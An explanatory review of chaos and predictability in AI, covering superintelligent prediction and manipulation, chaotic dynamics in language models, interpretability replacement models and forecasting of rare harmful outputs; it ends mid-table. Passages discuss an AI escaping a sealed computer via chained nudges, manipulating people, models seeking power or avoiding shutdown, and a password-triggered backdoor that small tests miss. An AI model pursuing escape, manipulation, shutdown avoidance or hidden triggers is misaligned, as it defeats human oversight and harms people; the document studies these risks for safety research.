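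*The Control of Dynamical Systems* introduces these methods with a motto often attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, the second half of which is too optimistic as a general rule: "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), control works only if the controller acts on the system in the same way as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and does so before the errors have grown too large. A pinball player who can only press the flippers does not meet these conditions while the ball is among the disks, so professionals choose the ramp.

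Critics also object that if planning required long forecasts of everything in the environment, humans could not plan either, yet they build aircraft that fly safely through turbulent air. To show that a superintelligence would have little advantage, Heninger and Johnson would need to show that humans have already found nearly everything that is predictable or controllable, and the pinball calculation gives no evidence of this.

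Heninger and Johnson accept that intelligence is still useful in a chaotic world. A superintelligence might predict long-run statistics better than humans can and find patterns that humans have missed. They warn, however, that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably or depend on the starting state. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), which they mainly wrote, adds that it is hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic, that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant, and that in some cases a controller can choose which chaotic pattern will occur. With these caveats, Heninger and Johnson concede most of what the critics say about skill. Chaos still limits forecasts, but it restricts skill only where a player can neither correct the motion nor avoid it.

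### Brains, emulation and manipulation

The same argument could apply to people. *Chaos in Humans* collects evidence that nerve cells can behave chaotically. In a network of guinea-pig neurons, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. When a light flashes fewer than 9 times a second, the retina responds the same way to each flash. Above that rate its response repeats every two flashes, above 12 it repeats every four, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. The evidence for the brain as a whole is unclear. Electrical recordings are clearly chaotic during an epileptic seizure, when uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, but researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise. AI Impacts concludes that both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour seem possible at every scale.

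At these rates, measuring the brain a million times more accurately would extend a detailed forecast by only the time an error takes to double 20 times, which is at most 0.2 seconds for the guinea-pig neurons and 10 seconds for the seizure. AI Impacts infers that nobody could predict exactly what a particular brain will do wherever its behaviour depends on this chaos.

A person's choices may be predictable well beyond a few seconds, even if her next few nerve impulses are not. For example, we can be almost certain that she will go to work tomorrow. Similarly, the rotating point in the earlier example stayed predictable for far longer than the logistic map that disturbed it. AI Impacts also accepts that much human behaviour is predictable, because the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic or may have steady statistics.

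The second inference concerns whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain on a computer. Any such simulation must leave out detail below some scale. If chaos carries the effects of atoms up to proteins, then to neurons and finally to behaviour, there is no scale at which the omitted details average out. AI Impacts reports estimates of the necessary computing power that range from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations a second, and considers it plausible that no simulation on an ordinary computer would be enough. It also notes that nobody had produced a simulation that behaves like the worm *C. elegans*, partly for lack of funding, although the worm has only 302 neurons and biologists have known their connections since 1986.

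Chaos would probably prevent an emulation of a person from doing exactly what that person will do. If the emulation only has to behave as the person might, a random closure could stand in for the missing detail, as in weather models. AI Impacts doubts that this would always work, because the right probabilities might themselves change chaotically.

AI Impacts also suggests that people who believe artificial general intelligence is possible mainly because brains can be emulated should become less confident. That is reasonable, but emulation only sets an upper limit on how hard general intelligence is to build. If that limit is higher than people thought, other routes are no harder than before. A stronger claim would be that some human ability depends on chaos. In rabbits, the part of the brain that processes smell is normally chaotic and becomes periodic when the animal recognises a smell,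 so chaos may well have a use there. But computers can run chaotic equations too, and critics argue that a random number generator could supply whatever unpredictability a brain gets from its atoms. AI Impacts describes supplying such unpredictability as the simplest possible use of chaos in the brain.

The third inference is that people may be harder to manipulate than some expect. A superintelligence could not find a sentence certain to work on someone by testing thousands of them on an accurate simulation of that person. AI Impacts thinks the best available predictions of people may be rules of thumb based on empathy, just as historical averages predict next month's weather better than a detailed simulation does. It suggested looking at how well humans can brainwash one another as a test, but had not done so.

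This is a stronger argument against a perfect script than against manipulation. Salespeople and fraudsters succeed without simulating anyone's brain. They watch how the other person reacts and change their approach, and they can try many people and concentrate on those who respond. AI Impacts points out that complete control of a brain would need precise inputs at microscopic scales, more than once a second. But a manipulator rarely needs complete control. She may only want someone to send a payment or reveal a password, and many different brain states lead to the same decision.

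### Competing with humans

AI Impacts begins its list of affected arguments with a story about an AI in a sealed computer. The AI says something that makes its user speak to the next person in a slightly different tone, which starts a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such a plan ridiculous because the outcome will depend on something chaotic somewhere along the chain. This inference is the best supported, because a small nudge cannot determine a distant result if nobody can correct events along the way, however intelligent the planner is. But AI Impacts acknowledges that few people's worries about AI depend on plans like this.

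A more common worry is that an AI would gradually outcompete humans. In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones, because long-term success depends more on rules of thumb than on detailed predictions. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They concluded that humans using specialised AI systems could compete with a superintelligence.

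AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence brings smaller returns in chaotic systems but thinks the conclusion is unlikely. Good rules of thumb are themselves hard to discover, and humans are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. The Swedish data may also reflect companies having to trade off intelligence against other qualities chief executives need, such as charisma.

An AI also does not have to come close to the limits of physics to outcompete humans, because a small advantage can add up over many contests. Suppose two companies compete for 10,000 independent deals, and one has a 51% chance of winning each. That company has about a 98% chance of winning more deals than the other, even though each deal is almost as unpredictable as a coin toss. This reasoning does not apply to a single contest, where the advantage is tiny, and it assumes that the weaker company never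 learns from its losses.

The critics' case for control depends on repeated access to the chaotic system. A controller that loses contact with the system can rely on its last correction for no longer than the prediction horizon. Chaos therefore strengthens restrictions on what an AI can observe and how often it can act. Without such restrictions, chaos protects people only where the AI cannot keep correcting its course and has no more predictable way to reach its goal.

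## Whether AI systems are themselves chaotic

An AI system can make forecasts, and it can also be the system being forecast. Predicting what a language model will write, or how it will behave after training, requires knowing whether small differences inside it grow. They grow in some settings and disappear in others. Most of the evidence so far is about the text that language models produce, with little about their general behaviour.

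### Three processes in which errors could grow

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer adds a correction to every list, using a mechanism called attention to base the correction partly on the lists for earlier tokens. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program either picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding, or converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. It appends the new token to the text and repeats the calculation. The smallest version of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 24 layers, 896 numbers per token and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens.

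The calculation depends on the network's weights, which stay fixed while it generates text. Training sets them beforehand through many small adjustments, each made to improve the network's predictions on a sample of text.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treats layers, training and generation as three separate processes, each with its own state.

| Process | State | One step | What a Lyapunov exponent can mean |
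|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | The numbers for every token | One layer | Average stretching over a fixed number of layers, between 6 and about 100 |
| Training | The weights | One adjustment of the weights | The rate at which two nearly identical runs separate over a chosen stretch of training |
| Generation | The text so far | One more token | Unclear, because two texts differ by whole tokens or not at all |

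The ordinary Lyapunov exponent is a long-run average for extremely small differences under a rule that never changes. None of the three processes fits that description. The layers soon come to an end, and each has different weights. In training, the data and often the step size change along the way. For the first two processes, researchers therefore use a finite-time exponent. If K steps magnify a small difference by a factor of at most s, the exponent is

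(1/K) ln s.

### Stretching and rounding in the layers

Farid measured this exponent in two small language models from the Pythia family, using eight short prompts. By the end of training, it was between 1.1 and 1.2 per layer in the 6-layer model and 0.58 in the 12-layer model. In both models, the layers together magnify a small change about a thousandfold at most. Individual layers stretch more than the exponent suggests, but consecutive layers stretch most in different directions. If these directions lined up, the 6-layer model could magnify a change roughly a hundred million times.

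Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tracked a small change through the layers of a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The change grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank in the last ones. When they doubled the change, its effect also doubled. A forward pass (one trip through the layers) is therefore sensitive to small changes, but it is too short to be called chaotic in the sense used for the weather.

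Two forward passes on the same text can also differ because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. If a machine keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, while adding the two small numbers first gives 1,001. Graphics processors handle several requests together in a batch, and they may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch changes. A prompt can therefore receive slightly different scores depending on which other prompts are in its batch.

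In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied how rounding affects Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, language models from Meta and OpenAI. They made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt and recorded the final list of numbers computed for the last token. The smallest changes were rounded away, leaving the output exactly the same. Slightly larger changes made the output jump suddenly, by amounts that depended more on rounding than on the change itself. Even larger changes had the effects one would predict from the network's derivatives.

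For the prompt "The capital of France is", the first regime ended at a change of about 10⁻¹⁰ in 32-bit arithmetic. Just above that size, changes in all directions grew by similar amounts, even though the exact derivatives range from about 615 in one direction to almost zero in another. The regimes moved to larger changes with 16-bit numbers and to smaller ones with 64-bit numbers.

Islam and colleagues call the middle regime chaotic, but their own results suggest that the behavior comes from the arithmetic. A single measurement of the largest stretching factor gave more than 900, while averaging 100 runs with a little added noise gave about 600, close to the exact value. The jumps were also small in absolute terms. In tests of Llama on general-knowledge questions, the final list moved by at most 0.015, and the scores of the top two tokens remained about 0.5 apart.

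Rounding can still change the output if two tokens are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues altered the prompt's numbers until the top two scores were almost equal, then tried a fine grid of further changes, none larger than 10⁻⁸ in either direction. In about 16% of cases, neighbouring points on the grid had different top-scoring tokens. They suggest that rounding explains many failures in systems where several AI agents work together, but they did not test such a system.

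### Near-ties between tokens

Suppose the token "so" has a score of 12.304 and "thus" has 12.301. If a disturbance reduces the lead of "so" by 0.002, a greedy program still writes "so", but if it reduces the lead by 0.004, the program writes "thus". The disturbed and undisturbed runs then continue from different texts, and the difference between them is no longer small.

Jaca and colleagues observed this in chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They used greedy decoding, which removes randomness from the choice of tokens, and made random changes of about 0.0003 to 0.0005 in size to the numbers representing the prompt. In about 90% of pairs of runs, both runs wrote identical text at first, while the difference between their internal numbers stayed small or shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs quickly diverged.

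They also limited how many recent tokens the network could use. With a very short window the runs diverged almost at once, and with a long one they diverged later. With windows of intermediate length, they often never diverged. In those runs, the window contained only identical tokens once the altered prompt had left it, so nothing remained of the original difference. In the logistic map, by contrast, a small difference usually survives and doubles.

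This affects how much greater precision helps. Suppose rounding can reverse the choice at one token in 2,000, and these near-ties occur independently. The chance that two runs differ is then about 5% for a text of 100 tokens and 63% for one of 2,000. Halving the rounding error would reverse about half as many choices, so the runs would stay identical for twice as long on average. In a chaotic system, halving the initial error adds only a fixed amount of time before the runs separate. The comparison assumes that the hidden difference between the runs does not build up from token to token, and that the gap between the top two tokens is no less likely to fall in a narrow range next to zero than in an equally wide range just above it.

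Jaca and colleagues regard the sudden separation as a sign of chaos and support this with recurrence plots, which mark when a trajectory returns close to an earlier state. The separation is clear, but it is better evidence of sensitivity to a single token than of steady exponential growth. All their evidence on generated text comes from one small language model.

Greedy decoding can also settle into a repeating loop, which rules out chaos. It must do so eventually if the program reads only a limited number of recent tokens, because only finitely many texts of that length exist. For Qwen2.5 with a limit of 1,000 tokens, the number of possible texts has more than 5,000 digits, so this guarantee has no practical use. But small language models often start repeating much sooner. When Farid had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continue 40 prompts by greedy decoding, 37 of the continuations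 were stuck in a loop within 320 tokens. The loops were typically about 23 tokens long.

Random sampling breaks these loops if the temperature is high enough. The program divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. In GPT-2, 68% of sampled texts ended in a loop at a temperature of 0.3, and none did at 0.9 or above. But sampled text is random in Lorenz's sense, because more than one token can come next, so two runs from the same prompt will differ even without rounding error. To test for sensitive dependence, a researcher has to give both runs the same random numbers.

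### Feeding back a blend instead of a token

A Lyapunov exponent is hard to measure when the program must commit to one token at each step. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removed this obstacle by feeding back a blend of tokens. If "so" has a probability of 60% and "thus" 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the list of numbers for "so" plus 0.4 times the list for "thus". Soft Thinking, a recent reasoning method, uses similar blends. In Jones's setup, the network read only a fixed prompt followed by the latest blend. The state is then a list of numbers (896 in the smallest Qwen2.5), the rule is the same at every step, and the blends stay within a bounded region, so the system can have an ordinary Lyapunov exponent.

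Near-ties still matter, but their effect is now gradual. For two tokens whose scores differ by g, the higher-scoring one has a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

where T is the temperature. A small change in g changes p at a rate of p(1 − p)/T. With T = 1, this rate is 0.25 at an exact tie and only 0.000045 when the scores are 10 apart. As T falls toward zero, the rate at a tie grows without limit, while for any other gap it falls to zero. Greedy decoding is this extreme case, which is why it ignores almost every small disturbance and then overreacts to a few.

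At very high temperatures, the probabilities respond so weakly that every start leads to the same blend. Chaos appears at intermediate temperatures. By changing only the temperature, Jones found chaos in 11 of 14 language models, and in four longer scans it occurred between about 0.6 and 1.9. Elsewhere, the loop usually settled into repeating phrases such as "is it is it" indefinitely.

Jones also steered the networks by adding a fixed list of numbers to their internal calculations. As the steering or temperature changed, the loop's period doubled repeatedly on the way to chaos, much like the logistic map's. With the smallest Qwen2.5 and the standard prompt, the loop was chaotic at about 7% of settings across a broad range, and at 30% in a narrower range that Jones chose for closer study. About three-quarters of a sample of these chaotic settings from the narrower range remained chaotic for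 100,000 steps, and the others eventually settled into a cycle. Chaos also appeared in a much larger network, a Llama model with 70 billion weights, at about a fifth of the settings tested in one region.

To see how rounding affected these loops, Jones tested 192 chaotic and 192 periodic settings in the smallest Qwen2.5 model. He ran each loop twice from the same start in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch layout.

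| Type of loop | Runs more than 1% apart within 1,500 steps | Different most likely tokens near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | 190 of 192 | 173 of 192 |
| Periodic | 10 of 192 | 7 of 192 |

When the layout was the same, the two runs agreed to the last digit in every case. The chaotic runs also separated at about the time the horizon formula predicts. For example, with an exponent of 0.35 per step, a rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ should reach 1% after about 92 steps. This is strong evidence that the loops are chaotic, because the exponent predicts when the runs separate as well as whether they do.

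The distinction disappears with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI work. Nearly all the loops, including periodic ones, separated within one or two steps. A single rounding in this format can change a number by up to about 0.4%, so rounding errors need little amplification to reach 1%. A difference between two runs at this precision is therefore poor evidence of chaos.

### Why the exponent for ordinary text is still unmeasured

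Farid cites Jones's experiments in a review but writes that nobody has measured the Lyapunov exponent of text generation. This is consistent with Jones's work, which measured the exponent of a loop that feeds back blends and takes only the latest one as input. Jones notes that an ordinary language model is a different system, since it feeds back single tokens and takes the growing text as input.

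The same review is also correct that researchers have measured the divergence of nearby generated texts, and it cites both Jones and Jaca and colleagues. Jaca and colleagues saw texts diverge, but could not obtain a reliable exponent because the distance between the runs jumped instead of growing smoothly. They instead counted the tokens before the runs first differed.

The finite-size exponent, which measures how fast errors of a chosen size grow, might suit ordinary text better than a single number for all sizes, which would hide how growth depends on size. For a language model that feeds its tokens back as input, the exponent would probably be zero or negative for differences too small to change a token, and high for differences just large enough to change one.

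### From different wording to different answers

Two texts can use different words and reach the same answer. Jones tested how often changing only the batch layout altered the answers to 256 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection.

| Language model and method | Correct answers | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, greedy chain of thought | 89% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Soft Thinking | 22–30% | 21% |
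| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, sampled reasoning | 74–90% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, sampled reasoning | 74–90% | 21.5% |
| QwQ-32B, sampled reasoning | 74–90% | 19.9% |

The last three rows give one accuracy range for all three reasoning models. Most of their instability came from reaching the limits of 1,536 steps for reasoning or 256 tokens for the answer. In the 477 cases where a model finished within both limits in both layouts, its answer never changed. When it reached a limit in at least one layout, its answer changed about 45% of the time, which accounts for all 132 changed answers in the sampled runs.

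When Jones raised the limit to 4,096 steps for one of the reasoning models, 17.2% of its sampled answers to 128 problems still changed. This rerun also used a different version of the graphics processor and a new stopping rule, so the two runs are not exactly comparable. Jones cautions that the experiments do not establish how often answers change when the model completes its reasoning.

When the same procedure fed back only the most likely token instead of a blend, 17.6% of answers changed, which is too close to Soft Thinking's 21% to show that blends make answers less stable. Tests on simple additions suggest that stability depends on how strongly the network favours an answer. At a temperature of 1, the smallest Qwen2.5 answered only 23 of 96 correctly with a short version of Soft Thinking, and a new batch layout changed 56% of its answers. At a temperature of about 2.5, it answered 90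 correctly, and the layout changed none. A strongly favoured answer often survives a change in wording because many different texts can lead to it, while one that is barely favoured over the alternatives is easily lost.

Jones also tested whether chaos made ordinary answers less accurate. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate when the corresponding feedback loop was chaotic. The gap disappeared after Jones controlled for problem difficulty. A chaotic loop therefore does not indicate that the same network will reason badly when it writes ordinary text.

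### Small changes early in training

Training can also amplify tiny differences. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) took identical training runs and slightly disturbed one. Very small disturbances early in training reliably made the runs diverge, but this sensitivity faded quickly as training continued.

Comparing the results takes some care, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. Swapping two of a network's internal units, along with all their connections, moves many of the weights but leaves the output unchanged. Kwok and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the two networks' weights both before and after matching up their units. They also checked whether networks with weights partway between the two performed worse than either, which would mean the runs had reached separate low points of the loss, the error that training tries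 to reduce. They then compared the networks' internal responses. They concluded that small disturbances can send training toward separate low points.

Training becomes less sensitive to small changes as it proceeds, whereas Lorenz's equations stay sensitive for as long as the system runs. Early training resembles a ball near the top of a ridge. A slight push there decides which valley the ball enters, but the same push has much less effect once the ball is on its way down.

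Training can be chaotic in principle. In the simplest method, gradient descent, each step moves the weights downhill by an amount proportional to the slope. Near a low point with curvature c, a step size η multiplies the distance from that point by

1 − ηc.

If ηc is 0.5, the distance halves at each step, but if it is 2.5, each step overshoots and ends 1.5 times as far away on the other side. Farid applied the method to a single weight u with loss (u² − 1)²/4, which has two low points. As ηc rose above 2, the weight began cycling through two values, then four, then eight. Above about 2.62, there was no cycle of up to 64 steps.

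Real networks seem to stay close to the threshold. Farid trained a very small language model, with one block of layers, using a range of step sizes. In 26 runs examined closely, the fastest-growing difference changed by a factor between 0.9998 and 1.019 every two steps. At the highest rate, the difference would take about 74 steps to double, compared with one step in the logistic map. Large step sizes made the outcome less predictable. With one set of starting weights and data, training failed at a step size of 1.68 but succeeded at 2.47. Because the network was so small, this result is weak evidence of how often the same thing happens in large ones.

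### Whether a small change can alter a disposition

A disposition is a tendency that lasts across many situations, such as refusing dangerous requests or deceiving the user. It resembles a long-run statistic more than a single trajectory. Two language models could word nearly every reply differently and still refuse the same proportion of dangerous requests, just as two trajectories of the logistic map have the same long-run average even after they separate.

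None of these studies measured a disposition. Islam and colleagues included prompts that ask for harmful content but recorded internal numbers and token scores, not whether the network complied. Jones measured texts and mathematical answers, and Kwok and colleagues measured weights, losses and internal responses. The studies therefore don't show whether two networks at separate low points have the same dispositions.

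A small change can also alter long-run statistics. In one region of settings for the smallest Qwen2.5, Jones found two families of loops, one in which the model writes "The existence" and another in which it writes "is it". At about a fifth of the settings, both were possible, and the starting state determined which one appeared. Near the boundary between them, a tiny disturbance could change what the model wrote from then on. It is unknown whether training has similar boundaries between dispositions.

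Researchers could test whether a tiny disturbance early in training changes a network's dispositions by training pairs of networks that differ only in that disturbance and giving each the same 10,000 test prompts. If a network behaves deceptively on about 1% of the prompts, the test would measure its rate to within roughly 0.1 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a difference of half a point between the two networks. Researchers would need many pairs, because a disturbance might change dispositions only occasionally.

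## What simplified models of an AI system can and cannot predict

A neural network is an unusual system to model because its developers have its exact rules but can hardly understand them. They can predict its behaviour by running a copy, but a copy takes as long to test as the original and doesn't explain the behaviour. Researchers therefore build simplified models. Some imitate the network's internal calculation with parts that people can interpret, while others describe only its behaviour, using a few numbers such as a failure rate.

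### How a sparse autoencoder works

An activation is the list of numbers that a language model holds for a token at some layer. Each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, so researchers learn little by reading the numbers one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few features, each ideally representing one concept.

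Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 1.2), and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). To score a feature, the autoencoder multiplies the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, and adds the results. The scores are 3, 1.2 and 2.76. It keeps only the highest scores, here just one, and sets the rest to zero. Multiplying the remaining feature's direction by its score gives the reconstruction, (3, 0). The remainder is whatever the reconstruction misses, here (0, 1.2), so that

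activation = reconstruction + remainder.

Training adjusts the features to make the remainder small while keeping few features active. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied many such autoencoders. A typical one, for Google's language model Gemma 2 9B, has about 16,000 features, with about 60 of them active on an average token.

In the example, the remainder holds 14% of the activation's squared length, but that share doesn't measure how much the remainder matters. In the earlier two-variable system, the dropped variable held only 4% of the variance, yet it determined whether the forecast grew or shrank.

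### What a high share of loss recovered can hide

To find out how much the remainder matters, researchers put the reconstruction into the network in place of the original activation and let the later layers run. They then measure the loss, which for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If L is the original network's average loss, L₁ the loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ the loss with the activation removed altogether, then

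share of loss recovered = (L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L).

Suppose L is 2, L₀ is 12 and L₁ is 2.1. The autoencoder recovers 99% of the loss, and the missing 1% is an average increase of 0.1 per token. If every token's loss rises by 0.1, the probability of each correct token falls by about 10% of its previous value, which is a mild error. But the average is the same if 99 tokens in 100 are unaffected and the loss on the other one rises by 10, which would reduce a correct token's probability from 90% to 0.004%. The share of loss recovered is 99% in both cases. Similarly, two forecast models can have the same average one-step error when one of them is wrong only in a rare interval.

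The share also depends on how much removing the activation harms the model's performance. If L₀ were 4 instead of 12, the same reconstruction would recover only 95%.

### What the remainder contains

Engels and colleagues tested whether the remainder is predictable. They recorded about 247,000 activations from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models, then fitted a formula that predicts each number in the remainder as a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. They report that about half of the remainder can be predicted this way, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. The remainder's size was easier to predict than its direction, with similar formulas explaining 70–95% of the variation in its squared length.

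The predictable half suggests that the autoencoder is missing features that a larger one could learn, but it is not yet an explanation, because each of its numbers is a sum of thousands of terms. The other half looks harder to remove. In the middle layers, its size stayed roughly constant as the number of features grew, provided the number active at once did not change. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each half, the one for the unpredictable half left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other. Larger autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

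Both the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error affect the network's output. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. The test replaced only one layer at a time, so the error passed through the layers above without further replacements adding to it. The test therefore doesn't show how errors accumulate when every layer is an approximation.

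### Replacing every layer

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's activation separately. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer language model and substituted it for all the MLPs at once.

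The replacement model chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. This confidence limit excludes easy cases, such as the end of a common phrase. Errors could also accumulate from layer to layer, because each transcoder after the first replaced layer received activations produced by the replacement model, although it had been trained on activations from the original. A program trained to imitate a driver has the same difficulty when it drifts away from the middle of the road and into positions unlike those in its training data.

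Ameisen and colleagues built a local replacement model to study a single prompt. They kept the original network's attention patterns, recorded the transcoder's error at every layer, and added it back. The model matches the original network exactly on that prompt, but only because of these corrections. A forecaster could likewise reproduce last week's weather by adding each day's known error to her forecast, but those corrections wouldn't help her predict next week's weather.

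Later studies replaced parts of other networks. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) starts from an ordinary language model and adds features that account for what changed when further training turned it into the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) covers a network that classifies images, and *DifFRACT* (2026) covers FLUX.1, which generates images.

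| Study | Treatment of errors | Match with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | One replaced layer, original layers above it | Loss rises roughly in proportion to the remainder's size |
| Ameisen and colleagues, full version | Left to accumulate | Same next token on 50% of the harder prompts |
| Ameisen and colleagues, local version | Corrected at every layer | Exact, on one prompt |
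| *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* | Left to accumulate | Same next token 86–91% of the time |
| *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* | Left to accumulate | Close for the last layers, worse for all layers and all parts of the image |
| *DifFRACT* | Left to accumulate | Same composition and style, different fine detail |

The percentages in the table are not comparable. The ordinary language model that the adapters start from already matched the reasoning model on 61% of tokens, many of which are easy to guess. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a language model with 0.6 billion weights, but on small sets of prompts from its own memory tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, still gives about 50% for full replacement on varied text.

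Despite 91% agreement, the two language models soon write different text when each one's output becomes its input. If their disagreements were independent, they would write the same ten tokens about 38% of the time, and the same hundred tokens less than once in 15,000 attempts.

### The right output for the wrong reason

A replacement model can match a network's output and still misrepresent how the network produced it. Suppose a network finds the currency of a city by first finding the country. A cross-layer transcoder could learn to go directly from the city to the currency. It would give the right answers, but it would wrongly predict that changing the network's internal representation of the country would not change its answer.

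*Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a toy network whose true calculation is known. The usual training penalty on active features can encourage the shortcut, because one direct step needs fewer features than two steps. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. Different kinds of transcoder sometimes give sharply different explanations of the same behaviour, so at least one is incomplete or wrong.

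Ameisen and colleagues checked their explanations by changing features in the original network and comparing the effects with their predictions. The results generally agreed, with some deviations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures whether a substitute for an MLP responds to small input changes in the same direction as the original. In the late layers of three Gemma 3 networks, transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a simpler substitute built from the MLP's own neurons, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Developers who want to predict the effects of altering a network therefore need to test how a substitute responds to changes, as well as whether its ordinary outputs match the original's.

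### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Developers may test a language model on a thousand prompts and then release it to people who send billions. A behaviour that never appears in the test can still appear every day in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast such behaviours without a replacement model. (This is a different Jones from the author of the feedback-loop experiments.)

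Their method uses the fact that a prompt that has produced only safe replies may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Most of the risk comes from the few prompts where it is highest, so they forecast how the highest value grows as the number of prompts increases. If p is the highest elicitation probability expected among n prompts, extreme-value theory suggests that for large n

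−ln p ≈ C n^(−a),

where C and a are constants. The researchers estimated both from the ten highest values in the test.

For example, suppose the highest probability of a harmful reply is 0.0045% among 100 prompts and 0.67% among 1,000. The values of −ln p are then 10 and 5, so each tenfold increase in prompts halves −ln p. The formula predicts a highest probability of 8% among 10,000 prompts and 29% among 100,000. If the same pattern held for all the riskier prompts, a tester who sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would have only about a 1% chance of seeing a harmful reply. If she sent each of the 100,000 prompts once, she should expect about four harmful replies.

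Jones and colleagues tested this on several versions of Claude, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful reply, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of replies. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size and release size, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and the typical error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

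They also forecast how likely Claude was to choose answers that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results may not apply to what Claude would do when free to act.

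The largest simulated release was about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas real use can be millions of times larger. Both sets of prompts also came from the same source, while attackers change their prompts when an attempt fails. More fundamentally, the method works only if the test includes milder versions of the dangerous prompts. Suppose a language model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain password, which occurs in one prompt in a million. A curve fitted to the probabilities from 1,000 ordinary prompts could not reveal the danger, because none of them would contain the password.

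### Failure rates over long tasks

Some simplified models of AI agents have only one or two adjustable numbers. METR, a research organisation, tested agents on 170 tasks, most of them in software, and recorded how long each task takes a human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it summarised each agent by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a human takes on tasks where the agent has a 50% success rate.

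Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If its 50% horizon is H, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/H),

as if H were the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks should complete 25% of two-hour tasks. A possible reason is that a long task consists of many short ones, and failing any of them ruins the whole. The forecast that meets a faulty interval in the doubling map follows the same law.

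The formula predicts that the horizon for 80% success is about a third of the one for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. METR found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so agents failed more often on short tasks than a constant rate predicts. Human success also fell more slowly with length. About half of the attempts succeeded at 1.5 hours and more than 20% at 12 hours, where the formula gives 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25% for 12 hours, which does not follow from a constant rate.)

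Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), withdrew the constant rate. He accepted a new analysis that used

S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k),

in which k = 1 gives a constant failure rate and a smaller k gives one that falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The table compares the two versions for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

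| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 |
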